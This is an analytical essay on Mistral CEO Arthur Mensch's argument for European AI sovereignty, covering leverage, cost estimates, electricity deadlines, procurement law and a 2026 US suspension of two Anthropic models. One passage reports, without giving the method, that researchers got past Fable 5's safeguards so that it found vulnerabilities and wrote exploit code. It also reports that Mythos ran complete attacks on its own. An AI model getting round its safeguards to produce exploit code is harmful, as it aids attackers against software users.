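# Arthur Mensch's case for European AI sovereignty

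## What Mensch means by sovereignty

Arthur Mensch is the co-founder and chief executive of Mistral AI, a Paris company that develops AI models. He argues that Europe must build its own frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest general capability of their time, along with the computing capacity and cloud services to run them. Otherwise, he says, it will depend on American firms economically, militarily and culturally. Mensch worked at Google DeepMind before he founded Mistral on 28 April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who came from Meta. In May 2026 he testified under oath, in a hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), that working at the big American companies had convinced the three of them an oligopoly was forming, and that they founded Mistral to counter it. By then Mistral had 1,000 employees, clients such as BNP Paribas,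 TotalEnergies and the French employment agency, and a target of €1 billion in revenue by the end of the year. Mensch's commercial interest in what he recommends is a reason to check his premises closely, but not to reject them.

### The chain from chips to applications

An AI product comes at the end of a long supply chain. Near the start, the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. Chip designers, above all the American firm Nvidia, design the processors (GPUs), and factories, mostly in Asia, produce them. Developers then build data centres with electrical transformers, cooling and a grid connection, and an operator wires thousands of processors inside into a cluster. A laboratory uses the cluster to train a model, adjusting its numerical parameters repeatedly until its output is good, and then to run the finished model for customers. The model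 reads and produces tokens, which are small units of text, image or sound, and customers usually pay by the token. Mensch told the deputies that one of his models costs €1 per million input tokens and €3 per million output tokens. The final stage is the application layer, which consists of products built on top of a model, such as a legal assistant, and may belong to a different company.

Mistral covers the part of the AI chain from servers to applications. It buys servers, assembles clusters, trains models and hosts them. It also sells a platform for deploying agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, and builds custom applications with large clients. Some customers run Mistral's software on their own machines and pay a licence fee. Mistral makes no chips and leaves buildings, electrical transformers and cooling to partners. Mensch conceded at the hearing that the company cannot,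 for now, offer the whole chain.

### Sovereignty as leverage

Mensch wants Europeans to think of sovereignty as business people do, in terms of leverage rather than isolation. He asked the deputies whether Europe could compete in AI without depending on suppliers from elsewhere, and answered "obviously no". In his view, Europe has nothing to bargain with if it imports all its digital services from the United States, but gains leverage if it makes some of them itself and perhaps exports some. He compared this to the European Union's trade negotiations, where exports of goods give the Union bargaining power.

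Mensch runs together two kinds of leverage here. One comes from having an alternative, because a buyer who can go elsewhere can refuse a price rise or a new restriction. 虎嗅网's *造，还是投降？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on Mensch's case, illustrates this with Galileo, the European satellite navigation system. The American military controlled GPS and deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000. Galileo arrived late and over budget, and it broke down for several days in 2019, but it let Europe refuse terms it would otherwise have had to accept. On this reasoning, a European model has to be good enough to switch to, even if it isn't the best in the world.

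The other kind of leverage comes from exports, and Europe's AI industry has little of it so far. Mistral makes about 75% of its revenue inside Europe, so at its €1 billion target it would sell roughly €250 million a year elsewhere. Mensch says European companies pay American cloud and software firms more than €260 billion, about a thousand times as much, so Mistral's exports would be too small to bargain with. ASML is a much better example of what he has in mind, since nobody can make the most advanced chips without its machines.

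Later in the hearing, Arnaud Saint-Martin, a deputy of the left-wing party LFI, asked how digital sovereignty fitted with Campus IA, a giant data-centre project near Paris that involves an Abu Dhabi fund, Nvidia and Mistral, which has a very small stake. Mensch replied that sovereignty is a path on which a country starts from the economy it has, moves resources to where they are lacking, and sees results only slowly.

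That is sensible, but it makes it hard to show that Europe is failing to meet the definition, because any current dependence can be called a stage on the way to sovereignty. The definition needs a measure of progress, and Mensch gave one in the same answer. He said that Europe imports 80% of its digital services from the hyperscalers (the very large cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and that this share should fall. By this measure Europe was becoming less sovereign. Mensch testified that the American share of the cloud and AI market was growing, though he thought Mistral's own customers and revenue showed the first signs of a reversal in AI.

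### Why he starts with AI

Mensch does not separate AI from the cloud, though many Europeans regard the cloud as a battle already lost and AI as a new one. He told the deputies that cloud services are AI with some storage and running of software around it, and that the growth and profit now come from models. He considers the rest (databases, hosting, virtual machines) a commodity that largely depends on operating open-source software well.

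Mensch argues from profit margins that Europe should start with AI and add ordinary cloud services later. A company with low margins can work its way up to more valuable products only if it sells in enormous volume, which he called the Chinese strategy. A small company with high margins can put its profits into research and add basic services once it is large enough. He put the gross margin on serving tokens at about 50% for an operator with around a gigawatt of computing power. Mistral does not expect to reach that size before 2028 or 2029, so for Mistral the figure is a projection.

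Mensch's plan starts from a high margin on tokens, and it could fail there. If several companies give away models of similar quality, the price of tokens will fall towards the cost of chips and electricity, and the margin will disappear. According to 虎嗅网, the whole dispute centres on the bet that when one layer of an industry becomes a commodity, the profit moves to the layer next to it, in this case applications. Treating cloud and AI as one thing is also a problem, because a hospital that buys a French model but keeps its patient records in an American database still depends on that database, and Mensch's sequence deals with databases last.

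### Three other meanings of the word

Others in the European debate use "sovereign" more narrowly. The least demanding definition requires only that data be stored on servers in Europe. This is easy to check, and any hyperscaler can offer it.

A stricter sense of sovereignty is freedom from foreign law, usually meaning the CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act), which the US Congress passed in 2018. The act requires a service provider subject to American jurisdiction to comply with a valid warrant or order for data it holds or controls, even if the data is stored abroad. The provider can contest the order, and if only the customer has the encryption keys, the provider may have little of use to hand over. The act covers access to data and doesn't give Washington the power to raise the price of a service or switch it off. Those powers come from ownership or from other American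 laws, such as export controls.

The remaining sense is European ownership, meaning who holds the shares and controls the board. At the hearing, Audrey Herblin-Stoop, Mistral's director of public affairs, combined the legal test with the ownership test. She said a provider of sovereign cloud services should be free of foreign control and its data should never come under American jurisdiction. Mensch immediately added an economic test, which was where the company reinvests in research. He said that when a foreign company fully controls a European one, all the revenue goes back to headquarters.

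Three cases show how far these meanings diverge.

| | Data in Europe | Free of foreign law | European ownership | Leverage (Mensch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European subsidiary of a US cloud company | Yes | No | No | No |
| Chinese open-weight model on a German server | Yes | Largely, if the operator is European | Server yes, model no | Some now, little over later versions |
| French model on Nvidia chips in France | Yes | Largely | Model yes, chips no | Yes for the model, little over the chips |

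An American provider's European subsidiary satisfies only the rule on data storage, which is why American providers like that rule and Mistral doesn't.

The Chinese model has a close parallel in real life. In October 2026, the German search engine Ecosia dropped Mistral for a set of models that includes the Chinese Qwen, GLM and Kimi, according to TechNode's *Ecosia switches from Mistral to open-weight AI models* (2026). Anyone can download the trained parameters of these open-weight models and run them on their own machines, under the maker's licence. Ecosia uses them through Melious, a European platform. *L'Allemand Ecosia lâche Mistral et ose évoquer l'énergie nucléaire française* (Cadot, 2026) lists sovereignty among Ecosia's complaints against Mistral, along with quality and nuclear power. Ecosia's chief executive, Christian Kroll, told Politico that Mistral relies on international investors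 and so is not truly sovereign, as relayed in *德国搜索引擎 Ecosia 押注中国开源 AI 模型* (杨, 2026).

Kroll thus held Mistral to the ownership test but then chose models from China. There is some logic to this, because the maker of a downloaded model sees none of the user's data and cannot take the copy back. Its nationality therefore matters less than that of a company whose service is used over the internet.

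Mensch answers that whoever only downloads a model has no say in what the next version contains, when it comes out, or under which licence. KIberblick's *Mistral-Chef* (2026), a German commentary that takes his side on this point, notes that Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3.1 Flash already carry licence conditions, which their makers can change with the next release. Still, Ecosia can switch between several competing developers, which is half of what Mensch means by leverage. It arguably has a better bargaining position than the customer of any closed model, which can be used only through its owner's service or with its owner's permission. The weakness is that the Chinese developers all answer to one government, and 虎嗅网 asks whether Brussels might itself bar Chinese models from critical industries. The arrangement looks sound for a search engine but would be a poor foundation for an army or a power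 grid.

The French model on Nvidia chips is difficult for Mensch's case because it closely resembles the Chinese model. Installed chips keep working whatever Washington decides, just as the downloaded Chinese model does, but in both cases Europe depends on foreign suppliers for the next generation. Leverage alone therefore cannot explain why Europe should accept the chips and refuse the weights. The explanation has to come from Mensch's argument about where to start, which is that Europe has researchers who can train models but no maker of AI processors comparable to Nvidia. That justifies starting with models but does not reduce the dependence on chips, and Nolan (2026), in *Europe's AI sovereignty is under threat*, observes that Mistral is relying on American technology even to approach the frontier. The legal column also needs a caveat. Mistral sells in the United States, and American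 courts can claim jurisdiction over a foreign company that does enough business there, so a head office in Paris does not guarantee protection from American law.

KIberblick defines sovereignty differently, as the ability to decide, and tests it by what it would cost to leave a supplier. For a company in Cologne, a model from Paris is as foreign as one from San Francisco, though it comes under a different legal framework. I think this changes the subject from a continent's bargaining position to a single customer's, rather than contradicting Mensch.

 

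Mistral makes the same shift when it is selling. AIthropology Lab's *Autonomy, for whom?* (2026) points out that in the company's product announcements, autonomy means an organisation's control over the model it uses, whereas at a conference on digital commons in Athens that same week, it meant collective control over infrastructure. Puel (2026) is closer to Mensch's testimony in *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective*, which looks for a course between the illusion of total sovereignty and resignation to vassalage.

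### How the case developed

Mensch first emphasised openness. Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023 for anyone to download, modify and deploy, and he later told the deputies that such releases were a way to decentralise the market and displace established players. He also made a cultural argument early on, telling The New York Times in April 2024 that AI models shape how people understand the world and that French and American values differ in subtle but important ways.

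Mistral AI's white paper, *European AI: a playbook to own it*, turned these themes into a programme for the EU, with the stated aim of a "self-reliant AI powerhouse". It cites publications from 2025, so it came well after the first interviews. In the foreword, Mensch warns of surveillance, economic decline and the erosion of democratic freedoms, but he is hopeful that Europe can win the race. daily.dev's *European AI* summarises the paper's four groups of proposals as talent, the single market, adoption (especially through public procurement) and infrastructure under European control. Many of the proposals are administrative, such as a four-year "AI Blue Card" visa that officials would process in 15 working days, or a fund for 500 joint doctorates a year by 2030.

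That phrase is hard to reconcile with what Mensch told the National Assembly's commission of inquiry into digital dependence on 12 May 2026. He ruled out doing without foreign suppliers, defined sovereignty as leverage, and said Europe had about two years to act before it became a "vassal state". The difference may be partly due to the audience. A manifesto can promise self-reliance, but the hearing is the better guide to what he means because he had to be more exact under oath, with deputies asking about Nvidia and Gulf money.

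In July, Mensch addressed companies instead of governments. Stan (2026) reports in *Mistral CEO* that he urged them to adopt open models, arguing that providers of closed models keep their customers' data and end up competing with those customers. The American suspension of two leading models in June had already provided a concrete example for his warnings about access.

In "Build or surrender", an essay published on LinkedIn on 15 October 2026, Mensch turned to criticising Europeans who would leave frontier AI development to others. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had argued in September that Europe could gain enormously from AI without developing the most advanced technology. Max Junestrand, the head of the Swedish legal-AI company Legora, agreed. Legora runs on models it buys, so it has a stake in the question. Mensch called the idea of forgoing frontier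 development "a fundamental mistake" (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*) and predicted "economic dependence unprecedented in the history of civilizations". Five days later, he said on a talk show that Europe would get "leftovers".

The essay also shifted his position on openness. In 2023 he presented open models as the remedy for concentration, and in July 2026 he still recommended them to companies. In October he wrote, "Dependence on others, even on their openness, is still dependence." These positions are compatible if Europeans publish some of the open models themselves. He had just lost Ecosia to Chinese open models, which explains why he now needed to add that condition. But his point about dependence also applies to Mistral's customers. On 6 October the company presented Mistral Large 4 as an open-weight model and promised the weights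 by the end of the month, without naming a licence. When KIberblick checked on 26 October, neither the weights nor the licence had appeared.

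## The economic argument and the two-year deadline

Mensch objects to dependence mainly because of what it would cost, which he estimates from Mistral's own accounts. The company spends the equivalent of 10% of its payroll on using AI. He told the deputies that all of Europe would reach that level within three to four years, and he put the total at about €1 trillion a year (the Assemblée nationale's transcript has "trilliard", meaning a thousand billion). If Europeans import the service, he argued, their trade deficit will grow by that amount and foreign companies will spend the profits on research elsewhere. Hosting the data centres would recover little of that money, because electricity makes up only about 10% of the cost of a token.

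### The €260 billion Europe already pays

Mensch cites the internet as a precedent, writing in "Build or surrender" that Europeans built applications and left the platforms to others. His figure of more than €260 billion a year in payments to American providers originally comes from *La Dépendance technologique Aux softwares & cloud services américains* (2025), which the French consultancy Asterès wrote for Cigref, an association of large companies that buy such services.

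Asterès interviewed the chief information officers of six large French companies, which spent about 2.2% of revenue on cloud and software. It assumed that small firms spend half that proportion, which gave a total of €66 billion for France. Scaling this by GDP gave €400 billion for the EU. The interviewees put the American share at 83%, or €330 billion. Asterès assumed that 80% of the value of these services arises in the United States, which left €264 billion.

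Mensch's wording is slightly off, because on these estimates companies pay American providers €330 billion, of which €264 billion benefits the American economy. Both figures leave out households and public bodies. Asterès itself considers the 80% its least certain step, and the estimates of market size that it used as a check run from €300 billion to €550 billion. Applying the same percentages to that range gives €200 billion to €365 billion. Trade statistics can't narrow the range. France records only €2.4 billion of computer services imported directly from the United States, against the €43 billion that Asterès estimates, apparently because most of the money moves between subsidiaries as profit, much of it through Ireland.

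"Hundreds of billions" is therefore a safe description, but "€260 billion" is too precise for a figure based on six interviews. Very little of the sum is for AI. A member of the EuroStack collective of European suppliers told the same commission of inquiry, in another hearing recorded by the Assemblée nationale, that cloud services account for a third of it. The rest is software, such as company accounting systems, which a good European language model would not replace by itself.

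### From payroll to gigawatts

Asterès equates its €264 billion figure with about 1.5% of EU GDP, which implies a GDP of roughly €17.6 trillion. Pay, including employers' social contributions, is a little under half of EU GDP, so a tenth of pay would be somewhat over €0.8 trillion. Mensch's €1 trillion is a generous but fair rounding.

The 10% figure is much less reliable. It comes from Mistral, an AI company whose engineers, by Mensch's account, no longer write code themselves, and he conceded that it adopts the technology faster than others. Only 20% of EU companies used AI in 2025, according to 虎嗅网, so the average employer would have to adopt it unusually fast to be spending a tenth of payroll on it by 2030.

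Mensch gave the deputies a second calculation, which starts from electricity. He expects each person to need about 1 kilowatt of computing within five years, or 400 gigawatts for 400 million people. A gigawatt costs $50 billion to build and run over five years and brings in $20 billion a year, so Europe would have to invest $20 trillion, and whoever owned the capacity would earn $8 trillion a year.

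That is eight times his payroll estimate and nearly half of EU GDP. The investment would exceed the EU's annual GDP. One deputy at the hearing compared a data centre of 1.4 to 1.6 gigawatts to the Flamanville nuclear plant. On that scale, Europe would need at least 250 plants of that size.

The gap between the two estimates comes from three separate doublings:

| Calculation | AI spending a year | Share of EU GDP |
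|---|---|---|
| 10% of payroll (Mensch) | €1 trillion | 6% |
| €10,000 for each of 200 million workers | €2 trillion | 11% |
| €10,000 for each of 400 million people | €4 trillion | 23% |
| $20 billion for each of 400 GW (Mensch) | $8 trillion | 45% |

(The last row counts a dollar as a euro, as Mensch does.)

About 200 million people in the EU have jobs, so €1 trillion is €5,000 per worker. Mensch used €10,000, which is a tenth of payroll only if a worker costs their employer €100,000 a year. The average European worker costs less than half that. He then described the kilowatt as what one employee needs, but multiplied it by 400 million, which is close to the whole population, including people who don't work.

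The last doubling is an inconsistency in Mensch's figures. He said that €10,000 per person for 400 million people makes 8 trillion, but it makes 4 trillion. The 8 trillion comes from revenue of $20 billion per gigawatt, or $20,000 per kilowatt, at one kilowatt per person. The €10,000 matches the operator's cost per kilowatt.

Mensch said €10,000 a year, or about €30 a day, buys 10 million tokens a day, which works out to his quoted price of €3 per million output tokens. At that price a gigawatt would earn about €11 billion a year, barely more than its cost of $10 billion. The 50% margin he claims doesn't follow from the prices he gave, though it could still be right, because customers also pay for input tokens and other models may earn more per kilowatt. His plan to start with AI depends on that margin.

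The 400-gigawatt and $8 trillion figures should be dropped. The payroll figure is high but usable as an upper estimate, and even half of it would be serious. Asterès puts the EU's energy imports at €360 billion in 2024 and the euro area's current-account surplus at €419 billion.

The electricity premise is the best supported. A gigawatt running all year uses 8.8 terawatt-hours. At an assumed €100 per megawatt-hour, that costs about €0.9 billion, close to a tenth of the annual $10 billion. If the operator really makes a 50% margin, electricity is only about 5% of what the customer pays.

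Mensch is less convincing when he says the deficit would grow by the full amount. An American company with a data centre in France also pays French taxes and employs French builders and technicians, while a European operator spends much of its budget on processors from abroad. His figures put costs at half of revenue, so buying from a European company might keep little more than half of the money in Europe.

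### Why two years

At the hearing in May 2026, Mensch said that in two years it would be too late to invest, because he expects richer buyers to have taken France's surplus electricity by then. Everyone else would then have to wait for new power stations. The surplus averages nearly 9 gigawatts. (Mensch also gave a figure of 90 terawatt-hours a year, which is about 10 gigawatts of continuous power.) American companies are running short of power at home and have the money to build in France before they have customers, while Mistral must first show lenders some demand.

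France can't simply withhold the power. Mensch told the deputies that European law requires neutral access to electricity and that groupings of municipalities, which may not see the larger stakes, choose the sites. The Campus IA project alone would use about a sixth of the surplus, and part of the project will serve the hyperscalers.

Mensch's larger forecast of demand weakens the case for the deadline. If France needs 40 gigawatts, as he says, the surplus covers less than a quarter of that. Most of the power would have to come from plants that haven't been built, and European companies could still compete for their output. The payroll estimate strengthens the case. At $20 billion per gigawatt, €1 trillion a year corresponds to about 50 gigawatts across Europe. France has 16% of the EU economy, so it would need about 8 gigawatts, and whoever contracted the surplus would control roughly all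 the capacity it requires.

Mensch goes too far in calling this process irremediable. He spreads the cost of a data centre over five years, and his own long-term customers sign contracts for five or seven years, so owners have to reinvest and customers can choose again. France can add generation, though new reactors take far longer than two years to build. Models can also run elsewhere in Europe, and Mistral already has a cluster in Sweden. But the first buyer keeps the site and its grid connection, which are the hardest things to replace.

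The history of the cloud supports Mensch's argument better than the electricity supply does. Europeans were free to build data centres, yet the American share of the market kept growing. A company with more customers can invest earlier and win still more customers, even without a physical shortage. The two years are best read as the time left to use the cheapest and most quickly available power. Missing that deadline could set European companies back a decade, but it wouldn't shut them out permanently.

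There is also a case for letting the Americans build data centres in Europe. According to Frederike Kaltheuner's summary, *Europe 2031*, a scenario that a group of AI experts published in June 2026, recommends building them at wartime speed to make Europe indispensable. Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, rejects this as begging for access and offering permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks in return. Mensch's electricity figure supports her on revenue, since a host earns little. It doesn't settle whether hosting gives Europe bargaining power, because a government can tax or close a data centre on its own soil whatever its share of the revenue.

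The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), an open letter from entrepreneurs and scientists, bases a different deadline on the EU budget for 2028–2034, which governments are negotiating now. Its signatories warn that whatever this budget leaves out will not exist before 2035. The budget period has fixed dates, whereas Mensch's deadline depends on how fast American companies sign contracts.

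### Building models or using them

Mensch's opponents could use his own numbers to argue against him. He told the deputies that customers usually buy a technology when it costs no more than half the value it creates, so spending 10% of payroll on it implies a 20% productivity gain. By that rule, a Europe that imported all its AI would pay €1 trillion and receive €2 trillion in value, leaving it much better off than if it spent the same years trying to catch up and adopted AI late.

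Ursula von der Leyen took essentially this position in her State of the Union speech in September 2026. The same month, Jim Hagemann Snabe, an AI adviser to the Commission and former co-chief executive of the software company SAP, urged Europe to concentrate on productivity. KIberblick reports that Legora's Max Junestrand considers a competitive European frontier laboratory unrealistic.

There are good reasons to doubt that Europe can catch up with the United States in AI. Mistral is spending €1 billion on research and development this year, while Mensch put American spending on AI at $1 trillion. *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, an opinion piece by Caudron published by the Brussels university VUB, argues that competing at the top is impossible, mainly because the best models help to improve themselves. Caudron wrote it just after Washington's intervention had cut customers off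 from Anthropic's Fable 5. Like Mensch, Caudron accepts that Europe could lose access to American models, but denies that it can remove this danger by building its own top models. Caudron would have Europe look for the most useful models and leave the most powerful ones to others.

Adoption is also where Europe has the most room to improve. Mistral AI's own white paper puts AI use among small and medium-sized firms at 12% in the EU and 25% in the United States, though the figures come from different surveys. A machine-tool maker that has never used AI would gain more from starting with an American model than from waiting for a French one.

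Jarek Kutylowski, the chief executive of the German translation company DeepL, agrees with Mensch, though he too has a stake because DeepL develops its own models. Constantin reports that Kutylowski pointed to software engineering, where companies already spend on AI models part of what they used to spend on engineers' salaries. Without European models, he argued, that money goes to the United States, which is also Mensch's argument about payrolls.

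The two sides disagree mainly about what will happen to prices. If models become interchangeable commodities, suppliers will have to compete, most of the gains will go to users, and it will hardly matter who trained the model. If a few suppliers keep a clear lead, they can wait until customers have reorganised their work around the models and then charge more. Mensch told the deputies to expect the second outcome, saying that AI companies invest at a loss to capture the market and raise prices and margins afterwards.

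Cloud and software customers have already had that experience. CIO Platform's *Rapidly rising cloud and software costs weigh on the European economy* (2026) reports a later Asterès survey of 54 chief information officers, which found that costs had risen by 8.7% a year over three years, and by up to 51% at contract renewal. But a company's data and habits tie it to its software far more tightly than to a model. Ecosia halved its costs when it dropped Mistral, according to 虎嗅网. Readers of the economics newsletter Silicon Continent disagree about how typical such cases are. One, who helped write a proposal for a public European AI laboratory, thinks the gap between open and frontier models is widening in independent tests. Another expects most users to settle for older and cheaper models.

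Mensch's argument is weak if AI is a true commodity, because imports are then cheap and the margin that should finance Mistral disappears. It is also weak if the leader takes the whole market, because a company with a thousandth of the American budget can't catch up. It works if a handful of suppliers have models close enough in quality that one more competitor holds prices down. That is plausible for the routine tasks on which most companies will spend their money, but much less so for the most demanding ones.

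It also suggests a cheaper aim than the one in his essay. Lawfare describes "AI latency", by analogy with countries that could build a nuclear weapon but haven't. Europe would keep the people and facilities to produce a "good enough" model quickly if it lost access to the best ones. The skills would be hard to keep, since engineers learn to train large models by training them. Some European laboratory would therefore need funding to keep doing it.

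The Commission hasn't fully chosen a side either. In July it launched a €30 billion plan for seven large computing centres, and a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn is training a frontier model for all the EU's official languages, according to Politico reporting cited by the Chinese news site 观察者网.

### His remedies and the law in Brussels

Above all, Mensch wants governments to be customers. When private customers commit for five or seven years, Mistral can borrow against the contracts and build faster. He wants public bodies to buy in the same way and to concentrate their money on AI, where he says Europe is strong, instead of scattering subsidies. He says the United States has done this since the 1940s. He also said that public demand makes up nearly 50% of Europe's GDP. That figure is roughly all government spending, most of which goes on pensions, benefits and salaries, so a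 purchasing policy could redirect only a small part of it.

The policy Mistral most wants is European preference, a rule that favours European suppliers when public bodies buy. It would probably raise costs for buyers such as hospitals and tax offices, at least at first. It could also amount to favouritism towards Mistral, which already gets about a fifth of its software revenue from public customers, because so few other European companies train large general-purpose models. Mensch anticipated this objection, saying that Europe must keep competition strong and that the state shouldn't dictate how suppliers use the money, but strong competition is hard to arrange with so few bidders.

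Another risk of long contracts is that today's best model may be mediocre in a year. KIberblick also calls purchasing the strongest lever, but says every contract should include a way out. A public body could combine the two ideas by committing for years to a volume of European computing capacity while staying free to change the model that runs on it.

His other proposals are easier to support, because they would help Mistral's competitors as much as Mistral. He wants faster permits for data centres and a way to reserve power for them, though a reservation for European firms would conflict with the neutrality rule he described. He also wants a unified market. He signed hundreds of documents and opened dozens of bank accounts to set up in about ten European countries, each with its own rules on employment and stock options. Mistral AI's white paper proposes a single registry through which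 every member state would automatically recognise company documents. Mensch added that Europe has about sixty telecoms operators and the United States three, so each American operator has a far larger budget for AI.

Mensch does not think that regulation protects European companies. He told the deputies that large firms can bear compliance costs more easily and that the Americans have more lobbyists in Brussels to shape the rules. The example he gave was Mistral, where compliance takes up only five of 1,000 employees, though a team of five would be a heavy burden for a new start-up. His point about lobbying is also an argument against European preference, which is itself a rule and needs a legal definition of "European" that the hyperscalers have every reason to contest.

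The Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026 to address the shortage of computing capacity and the dependence on foreign providers, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). The act would speed up the construction of data centres and sort cloud services into four levels of assurance for public buyers. Digital Policy Alert's *European Union* (2026) also lists a preference margin in public procurement among the proposal's measures. Some stakeholders, mostly from outside the EU, consider the proposal discriminatory.

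Some supporters of sovereignty find the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act too weak. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion (2026) conclude that it will probably preserve the status quo, because it treats dependence as a matter of information security and ties the stricter rules to "the preservation of public order". Most public purchases of AI, such as an assistant for drafting letters, would be unlikely to meet that test.

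The Act is not yet law. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to agree on a text, and Parliament presented a report on the Act on 11 November, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). Mensch's two-year deadline is May 2028. Even if Parliament and the Council agree in 2027, public bodies would still have to write tenders and sign contracts before Mistral could borrow against those contracts, so the Act is unlikely to bring much of the demand he wants by then.

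## Control, security and culture

The owner of a closed model sets its price and, Mensch says in "Build or surrender", which KIberblick summarises, can also restrict what customers do with the model and withdraw versions they rely on. He contrasts this with the internet, whose basic protocols belong to nobody. 虎嗅网 compares TCP/IP and HTTP, the rules by which computers exchange data and web pages, to public roads. Mensch argues that a state must be able to inspect and adapt the systems it uses, and rely on their remaining available.

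Mensch's contrast between AI and the internet is weaker than it looks. Nobody owns the internet's protocols, yet Europe still depends on the American cloud and software services it pays for, which run on them. But Mensch is right that a company can move its site to another web host after a dispute, whereas the customer of a closed model needs the owner's permission wherever the model runs.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

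Mensch warned the deputies on 12 May 2026 that a supplier could cut off the AI in essential services, and the best example of this came on 12 June.

On 9 June, the San Francisco company Anthropic, a competitor of Mistral, released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners for defensive work on software security. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, getting it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After the US government learned of their report, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department on 12 June.

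According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. More precisely, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order was a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a licence before any export or transfer of the models to a foreign person anywhere. Anthropic also cut off Americans, which the order did not require, because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

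| Date (2026) | Decision | Customers with access afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Fable 5: general public. Mythos 5: selected security partners |
| 12 June | Commerce requires licences for foreigners; Anthropic disables both models | None |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts listed organisations for Mythos 5 | Mythos 5: approved US organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls | No change until the next day |
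| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 | Fable 5: users worldwide. Mythos 5: approved US organisations first |

虎嗅网 gives 18 days for both models, which is about right for Fable 5. But approved American organisations got Mythos 5 back after two weeks, while on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its foreign partners.

The suspension ended after Anthropic changed the product. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and that it blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models. Lutnick then withdrew the controls. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", meaning the risk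 that the models would end up serving foreign military intelligence. Anthropic, which had a commercial reason to play the matter down, maintained throughout that the order was a misunderstanding because weaker models could find the same flaws.

The order's legal basis was uncertain. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had never before treated an AI model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Three of the department's own advisory opinions had also held that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026). An American customer with employees in Canada sued. None of this helped Europeans at the time, because lawsuits take months and Anthropic complied the same day.

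Mensch told Nolan the episode was a "validation", and he was right on the central point. A foreign government withdrew a commercial service without notice, for reasons that had nothing to do with Europe, and gave allied countries no exemption. Buying through a second cloud company would not have helped, because the models also disappeared from the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

Fable 5 also came back on different terms. The new classifier blocked harmless coding requests more often, and an older model handled them instead. Subscribers could use Fable 5 within their weekly limits until 7 July, after which they needed usage credits. Anthropic may have had good reasons for each change, but its customers had no say. That lack of control is closer to Mensch's everyday complaint about closed models than the suspension is.

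虎嗅网 overstates the damage in Europe when it writes of banks, hospitals and government departments suddenly losing their best tool. They had had Fable 5 for only three days, too little time for any hospital to reorganise its work around it. Customers could go back to Anthropic's older models or to OpenAI's, though these were also American. The loss of Mythos 5 was more serious for security teams, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that it stunted the cyber capabilities of allies. But Nolan writes that European firms and governments had already been scrambling for access to Mythos. Anthropic's choice of partners had kept many of them out before Washington acted.

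Europe also had no equally good model to switch to. Nolan judges that Mistral's models do not compete with the best American models, or even with some Chinese ones. A customer who had followed Mensch's advice would have used a weaker model all year, while everyone else lost a stronger one for 18 days. That is a poor trade for drafting letters, but it makes sense for systems that cannot stop for 18 days. Mensch's strongest examples of such systems are military.

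### Military code and military decisions

Mensch told the deputies that AI is now central to armies' operations centres, where it helps commanders make battlefield decisions and supports intelligence work. He said that Russia uses it on a large scale in drones, and that a country without AI-driven countermeasures cannot deter such an opponent with conventional forces. He concluded that France must master AI "from end to end". He can't have meant this literally, since he had already ruled out doing without foreign suppliers and Mistral makes no chips.

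In his most specific example, Mensch called it unthinkable that Mythos should scan the French army's code. A model that scans code for flaws produces a list of places where an attacker could get in, and with a closed model both the code and the list pass through the supplier's service. Anthropic required customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days to investigate misuse. A break-in at the company, or a valid American order under the CLOUD Act, could expose whatever it held.

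Refusing the scan is also dangerous, because an enemy with a tool as good as Mythos might find the flaws the army left in place. The obvious solution is for the army to run a capable model on its own machines. How well this works depends on how far that model is behind the attacker's.

Mensch says that Mistral isn't behind at all. Under oath, he dismissed the alarm about Mythos, then in an earlier preview version, as "fear marketing" by a competitor. He said that every developer's models, including some from China, had been getting steadily better at finding flaws for six months, and that Mistral's could discover all the vulnerabilities credited to Mythos.

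He described no test, and the conditions matter. Finding a flaw is much easier for a model directed to a file known to contain one than for a model searching a large program without hints. Anthropic's own comparison partly supports his point. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found in the Amazon report, and all eight models Anthropic named could reproduce the code that exploited one of them. But Anthropic did not name a Mistral model, and it considers finding those flaws routine work that reveals none of Mythos's special abilities.

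Mensch claimed only that Mistral's models find flaws. Nolan reports that in tests Mythos also exploited them, running complete attacks on its own. An army needs to know which of its flaws an attacker can use, so even if Mensch's claim is true, it doesn't show that Mistral's models could replace Mythos.

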